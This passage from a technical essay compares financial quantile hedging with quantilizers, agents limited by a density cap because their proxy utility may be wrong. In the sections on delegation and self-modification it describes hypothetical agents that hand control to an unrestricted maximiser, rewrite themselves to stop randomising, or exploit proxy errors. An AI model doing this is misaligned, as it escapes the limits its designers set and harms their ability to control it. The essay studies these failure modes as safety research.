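Armstrong and Brigo study traders who care little about extreme losses, perhaps because the bank bears them. Even a limit on expected shortfall, the average result in the worst few per cent of outcomes, has no effect on such a trader. Suppose the trader sells a contract that loses L with a tiny probability α. If L grows and α shrinks so that α·L stays fixed, the loss adds the same amount to expected shortfall. The trader's expected pain shrinks towards zero, because the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself. Yet the premium can grow without limit, because in many standard models the price of cover per unit of probability has no upper bound in the worst outcomes.

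This argument requires that losses can be unlimited, but the hedger's losses are limited because the hedger's wealth may not fall below zero. Armstrong and Brigo find that a limit based on a second, risk-averse utility function can restrain the trader. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) studies limits that apply throughout the trading period.

Basak and Shapiro propose a different remedy for their risk-averse investor, which is to limit the present value of expected losses below the floor. The investor then buys partial insurance against the worst outcomes and ends with more wealth in them than without the limit.

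### Efficient hedging

In *Efficient Hedging* (2000), Föllmer and Leukert account for the size of the shortfall by having the investor choose the strategy that minimises the expected value of ℓ(shortfall), where ℓ is a loss function. An all-or-nothing loss, with ℓ equal to 1 for any positive shortfall, gives quantile hedging again. A linear loss, ℓ(s) = s, minimises the average shortfall. A power loss, ℓ(s) = s^p with p above 1, is convex, so each further unit of shortfall adds more to the loss than the last.

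Krabichler and Wunsch show that, with a fixed target, the all-or-nothing loss, the linear loss and every power loss with an exponent between 0 and 1 lead to the same digital payoff. Under a linear loss, an extra unit of wealth in an outcome is worth the same whether the investor is 100 short or 1 short. If the first unit is worth buying in that outcome, so are all the others up to the target.

Under a convex loss, the value of an extra unit falls as the shortfall shrinks. The investor adds wealth to each outcome until the benefit per unit of probability matches the cost, and the best shortfall is

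min(a·(dP*/dP)^(1/(p−1)), b),

where the budget fixes the constant a. The shortfall now varies smoothly, and it is largest where cover is most expensive. It is also never zero, because the last sliver of wealth before the target removes almost no loss but still costs money.

The table applies each loss function to the investor who has 80 and needs 100 in a year, with θ at 0.4.

| Loss function | Average final wealth | Median | Worst 5% at or below | Worst 1% at or below | Chance of at least 90 | Chance of 100 |
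|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing or linear | 89 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 89% | 89% |
| s^1.5 | 85 | 89 | 60 | 31 | 47% | 0 |
| s² | 83 | 84 | 70 | 60 | 13% | 0 |
| s⁵ | 81 | 81 | 77 | 76 | 0% | 0 |

Even a mildly convex loss reduces the probability of full success from 89 per cent to zero. The chance of reaching even 90 falls by almost half, so the shortfalls are not all tiny. In return, the investor no longer faces a one-in-nine chance of ruin. With a strongly convex loss, they keep nearly all their money in cash and end a little above 80.

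When the amount owed varies, the linear loss changes the hedge. Covering an outcome reduces the expected shortfall by the outcome's probability times the amount owed, and costs the outcome's price times the same amount. The amount owed cancels from the ratio of reduction to cost, so the investor should rank outcomes by dP/dP* alone, as Föllmer and Leukert show.

In the ten-year call option example, capital of 0.693 gave a 99 per cent chance of paying in full but left about 80 per cent of the expected obligation uncovered. An investor who instead uses the same capital to minimise the average shortfall covers every outcome in which the share ends above about 30 and leaves those between the strike and 30 uncovered. The uncovered part of the expected obligation falls below 2 per cent, but the chance of paying in full falls to 56 per cent, and most of that 56 per cent comes from outcomes in which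 the investor owes nothing.

### Tail averages, tolerated losses and floors

The investor could instead minimise the average shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, a measure called Average Value at Risk. In Schied's solution to this problem, the best shortfall is still all or nothing if the missing amount is small enough. If the missing amount is above a critical value, the investor accepts a fixed shortfall in every outcome and adds a smaller all-or-nothing bet.

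For the investor with 80, the bet practically disappears. A portfolio that costs no more than 80 has an expected shortfall of at least 20 under P*. In this example, almost no outcome is more than 20 times as likely under P* as under P, so P* meets the density cap in the definition of Average Value at Risk at the 5 per cent level. The average shortfall in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes can therefore hardly be less than 20. An investor who keeps the 80 in cash has an average shortfall of exactly 20, but no chance of reaching 100.

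Barski's *Large losses* (2016) keeps the probability criterion but counts any shortfall up to a tolerated size as a success. If the investor with 80 tolerates a shortfall of 10, the target falls to 90. The chance of reaching it is 95 per cent, but the investor never ends with more than 90 and still loses everything in the other 5 per cent of outcomes. Tolerating small losses therefore reduces the frequency of large losses but not their size.

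A floor does limit their size. Krabichler and Wunsch adapt a proposal of Browne's in which the investor sets aside enough risk-free money to guarantee a minimum and uses the rest to buy a digital option that pays the difference between the minimum and the target. If the floor is F, the chance of reaching the target becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹((x − F)/(b − F)) + θ√T).

For the investor with 80, a floor of 50 lowers the chance of reaching 100 from 89 to 74 per cent. A floor of 60 lowers it to 66 per cent, and a floor of 70 to 49 per cent. The payoff still has only two values, 100 and the floor.

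## One choice by an agent whose utility function is not trusted

Unlike the hedger, the designers of a quantilizer do not trust the criterion their agent maximises. Taylor's theory of how to limit such an agent is simplest when the agent chooses only once.

### The definition, with ties

Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, and U(a) its expected proxy utility. Let h(a) be the total base probability of the actions that score higher than a, and e(a) the total for the actions that score the same as a, including a itself. A q-quantilizer takes action a with probability

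- γ(a)/q if h(a) + e(a) ≤ q,
- 0 if h(a) ≥ q,
- (γ(a)/q) × (q − h(a))/e(a) otherwise.

The third line applies only to the score at which the fraction q runs out. Actions tied at that score share the remaining probability in proportion to γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also uses this rule in its definition. Any other split that respects the density cap would give the same expected proxy utility.

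Suppose an agent has five possible actions and q is 0.1.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy utility | Probability under the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| Three | 0.15 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Four | 0.04 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Five | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |

Actions five and four supply 0.05 of the base probability. The other 0.05 comes from action three, and is a third of that action's base probability. Dividing each action's contribution by q gives the probabilities in the last column.

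The score of 100 is misleading because action five has a side effect that the proxy leaves out. The designers would value this hidden cost at 100 if they knew about it, so the action's true utility is 0. An agent that samples from γ has an expected proxy utility of 2.75 and an expected hidden cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so its expected true utility is 1.75. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected proxy utility of 13.5 and an expected hidden cost of 10, so its expected true utility is 3.5. A maximiser always takes action five and gets 0.

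### Taylor's theorem

The designers do not know which actions have hidden costs, so Taylor asks for a guarantee that holds wherever the costs are. Let c be any function that assigns each action a cost of zero or more, and let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a. The requirement is that, for every such c,

E_π[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q,

where E_π and E_γ are averages under π and γ. With q at 0.1, the agent's expected cost may be at most ten times that of the base distribution.

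This requirement is equivalent to the density cap, π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a. If the cap holds, multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the requirement. Conversely, for any action a, let c be 1 for a and 0 for all other actions. The agent's expected cost is then π(a) and the base distribution's is γ(a), so the requirement for this c is the cap for a. The cap also implies that the agent may never take an action that has zero probability under γ.

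It remains to find the policy with the highest expected proxy utility under the cap. Define φ(a) = q·π(a)/γ(a). The cap keeps φ between 0 and 1. Since the probabilities π(a) add up to 1, the sum of φ(a)γ(a) must be q. The expected proxy utility is

E_π[U] = (1/q) × Σ φ(a)γ(a)U(a).

The problem now has the form that the Neyman–Pearson lemma covers, with U as the ratio used for ranking. Let φ* be the quantilizer's selection function and u the score at its cut-off. For any permitted φ, the same comparison as in the proof of the lemma gives

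Σ φ*γU − Σ φγU ≥ u × (Σ φ*γ − Σ φγ) = u × (q − q) = 0.

Therefore, no policy under the cap beats the quantilizer, and another policy can equal it only by dividing the probability differently among tied actions. This holds even if scores are negative, because every permitted policy uses exactly q of the base distribution, so the term in u is zero whatever the sign of u.

The proof also shows why the agent picks at random. An agent that always takes one action a makes it 1/γ(a) times as likely as under γ. If it always took action four, its expected proxy utility would be only 5, and its expected cost could be up to 25 times that of the base distribution. The 0.1-quantilizer has an expected proxy utility of 13.5, and its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. When actions vary continuously, each action usually has a base probability of zero, so an agent that always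 takes the same one has no guaranteed limit on its expected cost.

Keeping every action whose score is within, say, 10 per cent of the highest would not be enough either. In the example, only action five qualifies, so the agent would be a maximiser. Ranking actions by score and setting the cutoff by base probability limits the multiple.

The logarithm of the largest ratio π(a)/γ(a) is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an agent that maximises its expected score minus a multiple of this divergence, and identifies the result as a quantilizer. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the agent instead multiplies each base probability by an exponential function of the score. In the five-action example, an exponential rule that makes action five ten times as likely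 as under γ has an expected proxy utility of 11.6, compared with the quantilizer's 13.5. The exponential rule gives actions one and two some probability that the quantilizer gives to actions three and four.

### A limit on the multiple of the cost

Taylor's guarantee is relative to the base distribution γ. If actions drawn from γ are already very harmful on average, the quantilizer may be even more harmful. The next table repeats the example with a hidden cost of 1,000 on action five, and adds a quantilizer with q = 0.05, which takes action five with probability 0.2 and action four with probability 0.8.

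| Policy | Expected proxy utility | True value if the hidden cost is 100 | True value if the hidden cost is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from γ | 2.75 | 1.75 | −7.25 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 13.5 | 3.5 | −86.5 |
| 0.05-quantilizer | 24 | 4 | −176 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 0 | −900 |

The 0.1-quantilizer satisfies the theorem in both columns. Its expected cost is ten times that of the base distribution γ: 10 instead of 1 in one column, and 100 instead of 10 in the other. In the column with the larger costs, it does better than the maximiser but much worse than an agent that samples from γ. The designers therefore need a separate reason to think γ is safe on average, and whether they can have one depends on the base distribution, not the theorem.

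A limit on the average hidden cost of an action under γ is enough for the guarantee to hold, even if the cost itself has no upper bound. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrongly says that the guarantee disappears in that case.

### An adversary with an error budget

Taylor also gives a second reading of the quantilizer, in which its designers state how wrong the proxy may be and q follows from that. Let V be the true utility. The designers assume that

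E_γ[|U − V|] ≤ k,

where k is the error budget. They know nothing else about V. To be safe, they imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy π, though not the action it will draw, and then chooses the worst V that the budget allows. The agent should choose the policy whose expected true utility is highest in this worst case.

The adversary has no use for making V higher than U anywhere, since that would spend part of the budget on helping the agent. The adversary does most damage by spending all of k on an action for which π(a)/γ(a) is largest. The budget allows a hidden cost of k/γ(a) there, and the agent incurs it with probability π(a). The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

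E_π[U] − k × (largest value of π(a)/γ(a)).

For any given largest ratio, the policy with the highest guarantee is the one with the highest expected proxy utility. By Taylor's theorem, this policy is a quantilizer. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, credits this result to Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy and proves it as a special case of a theorem that also covers other measures of the error.

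The adversary stands for the designers' ignorance of where the proxy goes wrong, and a designer who knew more could do better. A designer who distrusts the highest scores might want to skip the top 1 per cent of the base distribution and sample from the next 10 per cent. In the example, the agent would take action four with probability 0.4 and action three with probability 0.6, for an expected proxy utility of 3.8. It would never take action five, where the error lies, so its true value would also be 3.8, slightly above the 0.1-quantilizer's 3.5. But if the same error budget of 1 were placed on action four instead, the true value would be 3.8 − 10 = −6.2. The quantilizer's true value is at least 3.5 wherever the error lies.

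The budget must also limit the absolute error, or at least the average amount by which the proxy overestimates, because it is not enough for U to be right on average. Suppose action one is better than its score by x, and action five is worse than its score by 50x. Under γ, the errors cancel, because 0.5 × x equals 0.01 × 50x. The 0.1-quantilizer never takes action one, so it loses 0.1 × 50x = 5x, and x can be as large as one likes. If overestimates and underestimates can offset each other without limit, only an agent that samples from γ has any guarantee.

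### How to choose q

The theorem in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* shows that the best policy keeps the actions that score above some threshold, but leaves the threshold as an unspecified constant. A short derivation fixes it. Let t be the number for which

E_γ[(U − t)⁺] = k.

The best policy draws from the actions that score above t, so q is the total base probability of those actions. The policy's guaranteed true value is t.

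The policy guarantees t. Each selected action's score is t plus an excess. The selected actions have total base probability q, and the choice of t makes their excesses, weighted by γ, add up to k. The expected proxy utility is therefore (q·t + k)/q = t + k/q. The largest ratio is 1/q, so the adversary can subtract at most k/q, which leaves at least t.

No policy can guarantee more than t. Suppose the adversary lowers every score above t to t and leaves the others alone. The average error under γ is then E_γ[(U − t)⁺] = k, which is within the budget. No action now has a true utility above t, so no random mixture of actions has an expected true utility above t.

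The threshold and the guarantee coincide because the guaranteed value of a quantilizer is like an average whose running total starts at −k. Adding an action raises this average if the action's score is above it and lowers it if the score is below. So the agent should stop adding actions when the next one scores no more than the current guarantee. If several actions score exactly t, the guarantee is the same however many of them the agent includes.

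The left side of the equation has the form of a call option's price, with γ as the pricing measure, U as the share price and t as the strike.

When proxy utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under γ, E_γ[(U − t)⁺] equals (1 − t)²/2. If k is 0.005, t is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The top tenth of actions average 0.95, and the adversary can take away 0.005/0.1 = 0.05, which leaves a guarantee of 0.9. Doubling k to 0.01 raises q to about 0.14 and lowers the guarantee to about 0.86.

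In the five-action example, a hidden cost of 100 on action five uses an error budget of exactly 1. With k = 1, the threshold is 4, because 0.01 × (100 − 4) + 0.04 × (5 − 4) = 1. The agent keeps actions four and five, so q is 0.05. Its guaranteed value is 4, as in the earlier table.

If k is at least the average score minus the lowest score, which is 1.75 in the example, then t is no higher than the lowest score and the agent keeps every action. In that case q is 1, the plus sign has no effect, and the equation reduces to t = E_γ[U] − k. The table gives the best policy for several error budgets.

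| Error budget k | Best q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 (always action five) | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 (always action five) | 10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 (sampling from γ) | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 (sampling from γ) | −7.25 |

The last row corresponds to the hidden cost of 1,000. Taylor's version of the problem also allows the agent to do nothing, which has a value of zero. The agent should do nothing whenever t is negative, which in this example is when k is above 2.75.

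The best policy changes from full maximisation to plain imitation as k rises from 0.95 to 1.75, so the designers have to know k quite precisely. Underestimating it can do a lot of harm, because the agent multiplies any extra error by up to 1/q. If they assume that k is 0.9 when it is really 2, the agent always takes action five, whose true value can be as low as −100. The example is unusually sensitive to k because one rare action scores far above all the others. With evenly spread scores, q changes only with the square root of k.

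Rare actions also make k hard to measure. In the example, all of the error comes from one action that γ produces once in a hundred draws. Someone who checked 50 draws by hand would have a 60 per cent chance of never seeing that action, and in that case would conclude that the proxy was perfect.

### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

One objection to quantilizers is that they are essentially maximisers with a restricted output. A q-quantilizer performs about as well as a maximiser that can make only log2(1/q) binary choices, or bits. For a 0.01-quantilizer this is about 6.6 bits. On this view, quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of keeping an AI safe by limiting its output, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

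The restricted maximiser can match the quantilizer if it can name actions by their position in a long list drawn from γ in advance. On average, one action in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so such an action almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 1/q places. Naming its position takes a few bits more than log2(1/q). Conversely, the quantilizer can match the restricted maximiser if γ gives every plan that can be written in n bits a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ or more. The best such plan then makes up at least that fraction of the base distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well.

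The second direction depends on a base distribution, such as one that generates random computer programs, in which harmful plans with short descriptions have a substantial probability. A distribution of human actions need not have this property. A plan to take over other people's computers may take only a few words to describe, but almost nobody carries one out.

Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick get it to make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer that samples from their control signals, with a score that ranks successes above failures, will always make coffee. It uses its two bits of choice to select among things that people did with the joystick. If γ consisted of random motor signals instead, nearly all of them would make the robot twitch on the floor. The designers would need a tiny q to get any coffee, and a cap of 1/q would then permit almost anything. The safety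 of the result therefore depends on γ as well as on the number of bits, which measures only how far the agent moves away from γ.

A maximiser restricted to a list of N actions drawn from γ has the quantilizer's guarantee only if it draws a new list for each choice. Taking the best of N new draws cannot make any action more than N times as likely as it is under γ, because an action must be drawn before it can be chosen. The agent therefore satisfies the density cap with q = 1/N. If the list were fixed, the agent would always take the same action, and the hidden harm from that action could be any multiple of the average under γ.

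In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the obvious way to build a quantilizer is to train a model to imitate human actions, sample from it about 1/q times and keep a high-scoring result. The number of bits gained grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so 20 bits take about a million samples. The post expresses doubt that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. It also argues that lowering q increases the agent's danger and capability to the same extent, because unusually effective actions and unusually harmful ones are both rare under γ.

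MIRI reports one proposal of Taylor's for avoiding this trade-off, called targeted impact, which requires the agent to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* finds that this proposal has the same condition as the ordinary quantilizer, and says it is unclear where the improvement comes from. In response to the general complaint about quantilizers, a commenter there says that they are meant to be safer than agents that search freely for high scores, not safer than the model they sample from, and that they are useful when that model is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter adds that training a second model on the selected outputs might reduce the computation needed for sampling.

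### Delegating to a maximiser

An agent that only has to do well enough might do so by building another agent that maximises. MIRI raises this as an objection to satisficing and argues that quantilizers can avoid it. Building a maximiser is a good way to get a high score, but if that action is very unlikely under γ, a quantilizer will rarely choose it.

The reply follows from Taylor's theorem if "build a maximiser and hand over control" is counted among the actions in the base distribution. The hidden cost of that action is whatever harm the new agent does. Action five in the example could be such an action, and the 0.1-quantilizer would take it with probability 0.1 instead of 1. MIRI slightly overstates the point in writing that a quantilizer which considers delegation bizarre "will avoid" it. Under the cap, delegation is sure to be rare only if its probability under γ is much smaller than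 q.

If one human action in 10,000 launches a maximiser, and all of these actions rank at the top, a 0.01-quantilizer launches one with probability 1 in 100. The probability rises to 1 in 10 at q = 0.001, and a launch is certain at q = 0.0001.

A comment on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argues that if the error budget holds, delegation is already covered, since a plan that builds a harmful optimiser must have a very low base probability. The hard part is finding a γ for which the budget holds. Simple distributions over plans do not clearly separate plans that create optimisers from the rest, so most of the top-ranked plans may be ones that create optimisers. The commenter suggests drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and assuming larger errors outside them.

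Another commenter expects a distribution of human behaviour to be safer, because humans are not quantilizers and so never rewrite themselves to stop being one. But humans do build other agents. If they are equally likely to build a quantilizer and a plain maximiser, a quantilizer using this distribution has no evident reason to prefer building the quantilizer.

A related worry is that the agent might rewrite itself to stop randomising. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* proves that an agent with an ordinary utility function can be content to randomise only among actions that are all optimal. An agent that only wanted a high U would therefore remove the random draw from the top fraction if it could.

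The post's solution is to make the worst-case criterion itself the agent's goal. In the five-action example with k = 1, always taking action five guarantees a value of 0, and the guaranteed value of every other single action is negative. The mixture of actions four and five guarantees 4, so an agent with this goal has a good reason to keep its random draw. For an agent that acts over time, the post shows how to update the goal so that the agent never gains by replacing it. The post acknowledges that this update has a drawback, because after each observation the agent must take into account what it would have done if it had observed something else.

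## Whether the hedging theorem carries over to choosing actions

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the most probable success set affordable with the hedger's available capital and the highest expected proxy utility a quantilizer can achieve under its density cap. The hedging theorem can justify limited optimisation only if its terms play the same roles when actions replace market outcomes, and most of them do not. The translation below is a new derivation from the two theorems, not a published result.

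### The two problems term by term

In the proof of Taylor's theorem, an agent with policy π has the selection function φ = q·π/γ and an expected proxy utility of E_γ[φU]/q. The table compares the agent's problem with the investor's.

| | Investor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What φ selects | Market outcomes | Actions |
| Quantity maximised | E[φ] under P | E[φU] under γ |
| Ratio used for ranking | (dP/dP*)/H | U |
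| Budget | V0/H0, the fraction of the full price available | q, because probabilities add up to 1 |
| Reason for φ ≤ 1 | Covering a claim twice is useless | The density cap |
| Reason for φ ≥ 0 | Wealth may not fall below zero | Probabilities cannot be negative |
| Effect of a smaller budget | Lower chance of success | Higher expected proxy utility |
| Where failures occur | Outside the selected set | Inside the selected set |
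| Role of randomness | Uses up money left at the cut-off | Protects against errors in the score |

Most of the differences arise because the agent's φ determines how likely each action is, whereas the investor's φ has no effect on how likely each market outcome is. The market draws its outcome from P whatever the investor does, and φ affects what the investor can pay.

No rule stops an investor from exceeding the upper limit on φ. In the four-state market, where the claim is 1 in every state, an investor with 0.4 could spend it all on two tickets for state one, but this would lower the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4. For the agent, however, the upper limit is the whole safety rule. Without it, the 0.1-quantilizer in the five-action example would always take action five, with φ equal to 10, and so would be a maximiser.

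The lower limit stops the investor from running up debts in the abandoned outcomes. The agent needs no such rule because probabilities cannot be negative.

The budgets also differ in kind. The investor's money is scarce for reasons outside the hedging problem, and the investor may leave some of it unspent, whereas the agent always uses exactly q. A common action takes up more of q than a rare one, regardless of which is more harmful.

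### Why a smaller budget has opposite effects

Let G(β) be the largest total achievable under the lemma with a budget of β. G rises with β, but more and more slowly, because each extra unit of budget goes to a possibility with a lower ratio.

The investor's result is G(β). The agent's result is G(q)/q, because the probabilities of the selected actions must be rescaled to add up to 1. As the budget shrinks, the total G falls but the average G(q)/q rises, since only the best possibilities remain.

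The next table applies this to the four-state market and the five-action example.

| Budget | Investor's expected success ratio | Agent's expected proxy utility | Density cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 |

An investor with 1 per cent of the full price can do almost nothing, whereas an agent with q at 0.01 is a maximiser in this example. If anything in the agent's problem corresponds to money, it is the cap 1/q, which limits how far the agent may depart from γ. Lowering q raises this cap, so someone who lowered q because hedging had taught them that a smaller budget means a more modest aim would make the agent more dangerous.

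### The quantilizer's score as a tail average

A quantilizer's expected proxy utility is the average score of the top fraction q of the base distribution. Taken over the worst outcomes instead, this average is the Average Value at Risk already described, which also has the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk. Banking regulators use it to set capital requirements. (Föllmer and Leukert use "expected shortfall" for a different quantity, the investor's average shortfall over all outcomes.)

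Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the expected shortfall of a financial position X at level α is

ES_α(X) = the highest value of E_Q[−X] over all distributions Q with dQ/dP ≤ 1/α.

Now replace P with γ, α with q and X with −U. The right-hand side becomes the highest expected proxy utility of any policy under the density cap, so

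E_π[U] for the q-quantilizer = ES_q(−U).

The minus sign is needed because gains are positive in X, while expected shortfall measures losses. Schied states the formula for liabilities, where the sign already matches the quantilizer's.

The distribution that reaches the maximum is also familiar. According to Ghossoub, Hall and Saunders (2020), in *Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions*, it multiplies the original probabilities by the full 1/q above a cut-off u and by zero below it. At the cut-off, it multiplies them by 1/q times the fraction

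(q − γ(U > u)) / γ(U = u).

This is the quantilizer's rule, including its treatment of ties. In the five-action example with q at 0.1, the fraction of action three is (0.1 − 0.05)/0.15 = 1/3, as before.

Herdegen and Munari credit the first complete derivation of the formula to a 2002 textbook by Föllmer and Schied, who used a Neyman–Pearson-type argument. So Föllmer, one of the two inventors of quantile hedging, helped to prove, for bounded payoffs, the optimisation result behind the quantilizer 13 years before Taylor proposed quantilizers.

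The formula relies on the agent being able to keep a fraction of the action at the cut-off. Herdegen and Munari discuss an older risk measure, the worst average loss over any event with probability above α. It equals expected shortfall when no single outcome has positive probability, but not in general. The older measure corresponds to an agent that must keep or discard each action whole. In the five-action example, the best such agent keeps actions three and five, which make up 0.16 of γ, and has an expected proxy utility of about 9.1 instead of 13.5. It leaves out action four, which scores higher than action three, because adding it would lower the probability of choosing action five.

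A second formula, which Ghossoub and colleagues attribute to Rockafellar and Uryasev, expresses the tail average as a minimum:

E_π[U] for the q-quantilizer = the lowest value of b + E_γ[(U − b)⁺]/q over all numbers b.

Setting b to the threshold t from the error-budget problem makes the right-hand side t + k/q. Subtracting the adversary's k/q leaves t, which confirms that no quantilizer can guarantee more than t.

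The tail average also measures possible harm. If c is the hidden cost of each action, the highest expected cost that a policy under the cap can have is the average of c over the costliest fraction q of γ. Taylor's bound, E_γ[c]/q, is the largest value this average can have when only the mean cost is known. The average reaches this bound when all the cost lies in a fraction q of γ or less.

Suppose the mean cost under the base distribution is 1 and q is 0.1. If one rare action carries all the cost, the quantilizer's expected cost can reach 10. If half of the base distribution has a cost of 2 and the other half has none, the expected cost cannot exceed 2. Designers who know how widely the costs are spread can therefore get a tighter bound without knowing which actions are harmful.

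A bank calculates expected shortfall from the worst distribution that the cap allows, whereas the quantilizer chooses the best one, so the identity does not make the quantilizer cautious in the banker's sense. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, report that training agents to improve their results in the bad tail uses data inefficiently, because the training concentrates on the tail and overlooks many of the sampled runs. A quantilizer built by sampling is similarly inefficient, since at q = 0.01 it discards about 99 of every 100 draws.

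The quantilizer's tail consists of actions, and each action's score is already an average over its possible outcomes. An action with a small chance of a large prize therefore ranks no higher than a safe action with the same expected score.

### Where the failures fall

The investor's failures lie outside the selected set, and adding an outcome to the set removes one of them.

An action that the agent leaves out of its set never happens, so it does no harm. All the harm comes from actions in the set whose scores are too high, and the designers can't identify these, or they would correct the scores. Adding more actions to the set makes each bad one less likely to be chosen, because the probability is spread over more alternatives, but it doesn't remove any of them.

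This is why the random draw matters more for the agent than for the investor. The investor uses it only to spend the money left over at the cut-off. Tossing a coin between two hedging strategies gives the average of their success probabilities, which is never higher than the better of the two. For the agent, the draw limits how much probability a bad action can receive.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is probably safe even though the chooser has not inspected any of the apples. But the comparison leaves out the ranking. If the heap holds 1,000 apples and a 0.01-quantilizer draws from the ten that look best, a rotten apple that looks good enough to be among them has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, rather than 1 in 1,000.

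A preference for common actions does not give the same protection if the agent still settles on one action. *When to use quantilization* makes this point about agents that combine an action's utility and its base probability into a single score and maximise it. In the five-action example, suppose the agent subtracts a penalty of λ·ln(1/γ(a)) from each action's utility. It always takes action five if λ is below about 25, and always takes action one if λ is higher. Even when λ is just below that threshold and the penalty for rarity is heavy, the agent makes action five 100 times as likely as it is under γ.

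### An agent that tries to reach a goal

Quantile hedging maximises a probability, and a quantilizer maximises an average score. The closer counterpart of the hedger is an agent that wants its action to belong to a goal set S, such as the set of plans that would finish a given task. Under the density cap, its problem is to

maximise π(S) subject to π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

Adding up the cap over the actions in S gives π(S) ≤ γ(S)/q, and no probability can exceed 1. The greatest possible chance of success is therefore

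min(1, γ(S)/q).

The agent can always reach it. If γ(S) is at least q, the agent samples from γ restricted to S and is certain to succeed. If γ(S) is less than q, the agent makes every action in S 1/q times as likely as under γ and divides the remaining probability among the other actions in proportion to γ.

The investor could also fix a chance of success and look for the least capital. The agent's version is to fix a success probability p and look for the smallest cap M = 1/q. If p is no more than γ(S), the agent can simply sample from γ, so M is 1. Otherwise the agent needs M·γ(S) ≥ p, and the smallest cap is

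M = p/γ(S).

Suppose an action drawn from γ reaches the goal 2 per cent of the time, and the designers want a success rate of 90 per cent. The smallest cap that allows this is 0.9/0.02 = 45, so the agent's expected hidden cost may be up to 45 times that of the base distribution. Guaranteed success would need a cap of 50.

Accepting some failure saves the agent much less than it saves the hedger. The table compares this agent with the investor in the ten-year call example.

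| Accepted probability of failure | Smallest cap | Cap as a fraction of the cap for certain success | Investor's capital as a fraction of the full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 47.5 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 45 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The investor saves two thirds of the money by accepting a 10 per cent chance of failure, because a few outcomes are far more expensive to cover than the rest. But each unit of base probability in the agent's goal set S contributes the same amount to success, so the cap falls only in proportion to p.

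### When the goal is easy

If γ(S) is larger than q, the agent can reach its goal without using the whole cap. Suppose 30 per cent of ordinary actions succeed and q is 0.1. The cap allows the agent to make an action up to ten times as likely as it is under γ. Sampling from γ restricted to S guarantees success and makes each successful action only 3.3 times as likely.

A quantilizer with a pass-or-fail score produces this gentler policy because of its rule for ties. All the actions in S have the same score, so it divides the probability among them in proportion to γ, and lowering q further changes nothing. For the joystick-controlled robot that made coffee half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer with this score at most doubles the probability of any action, although its cap would allow a factor of four. With a finer score, it would multiply the probabilities of the best-scoring half of the successes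 by four, and errors in the score might matter there.

An agent that cares only about the success probability π(S) is indifferent between the gentler policy and any other policy that stays inside S, including one that makes a harmful action ten times as likely. Krabichler and Wunsch's investor was indifferent in the same way between putting a small stake in the start-up and putting in their entire wealth. The preference for staying close to γ therefore has to come from the tie rule.

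MIRI traces the quantilizer to satisficing, which a goal set can also express as a pass mark s. If S contains every action that scores at least s, then sampling from γ restricted to S is a quantilizer with q = γ(S). Designers can fix either the fraction q, which limits how much more likely any action can become, or the pass mark, which only guarantees a minimum score. In the five-action example, a pass mark of 3 keeps actions three, four and five and makes each five times as likely. A pass mark of 50 keeps only action five, so the designers would still need a cap on the increase in probability.

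Choosing the pass mark is also an open problem in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong, gives its quantilising agent a fixed threshold and leaves open when an agent could instead adjust the threshold as it interacts with its environment.

In a comment on *When to use quantilization*, a reader applies the idea of a pass mark to teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If pay rises with every point, all teachers have a reason to teach to the test. If pay depends only on passing, good teachers who care about real learning can expect to pass without teaching to the test, though weak teachers may still do it. According to the reply, random selection above a threshold works best when the base distribution contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance". That amount has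 no obvious limit if teachers respond to the rule, because they might all exploit it as far as they can.

### Tasks of different difficulty

The hedger's large savings do have a counterpart when the agent faces tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose the agent receives a random task x, and an action sampled from γ succeeds at it with probability g(x). The agent can choose a different cap M(x) for each task, from 1, which means sampling from γ itself, up to 1/g(x), which makes success certain. Its chance of success at task x is then M(x)·g(x).

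Suppose also that, for every task, an ordinary action has an average hidden cost of at most k. The agent's expected hidden cost is then at most k times the average of M(x). If the designers limit that average, the problem becomes

maximise the average of M(x)·g(x) subject to a limit on the average of M(x).

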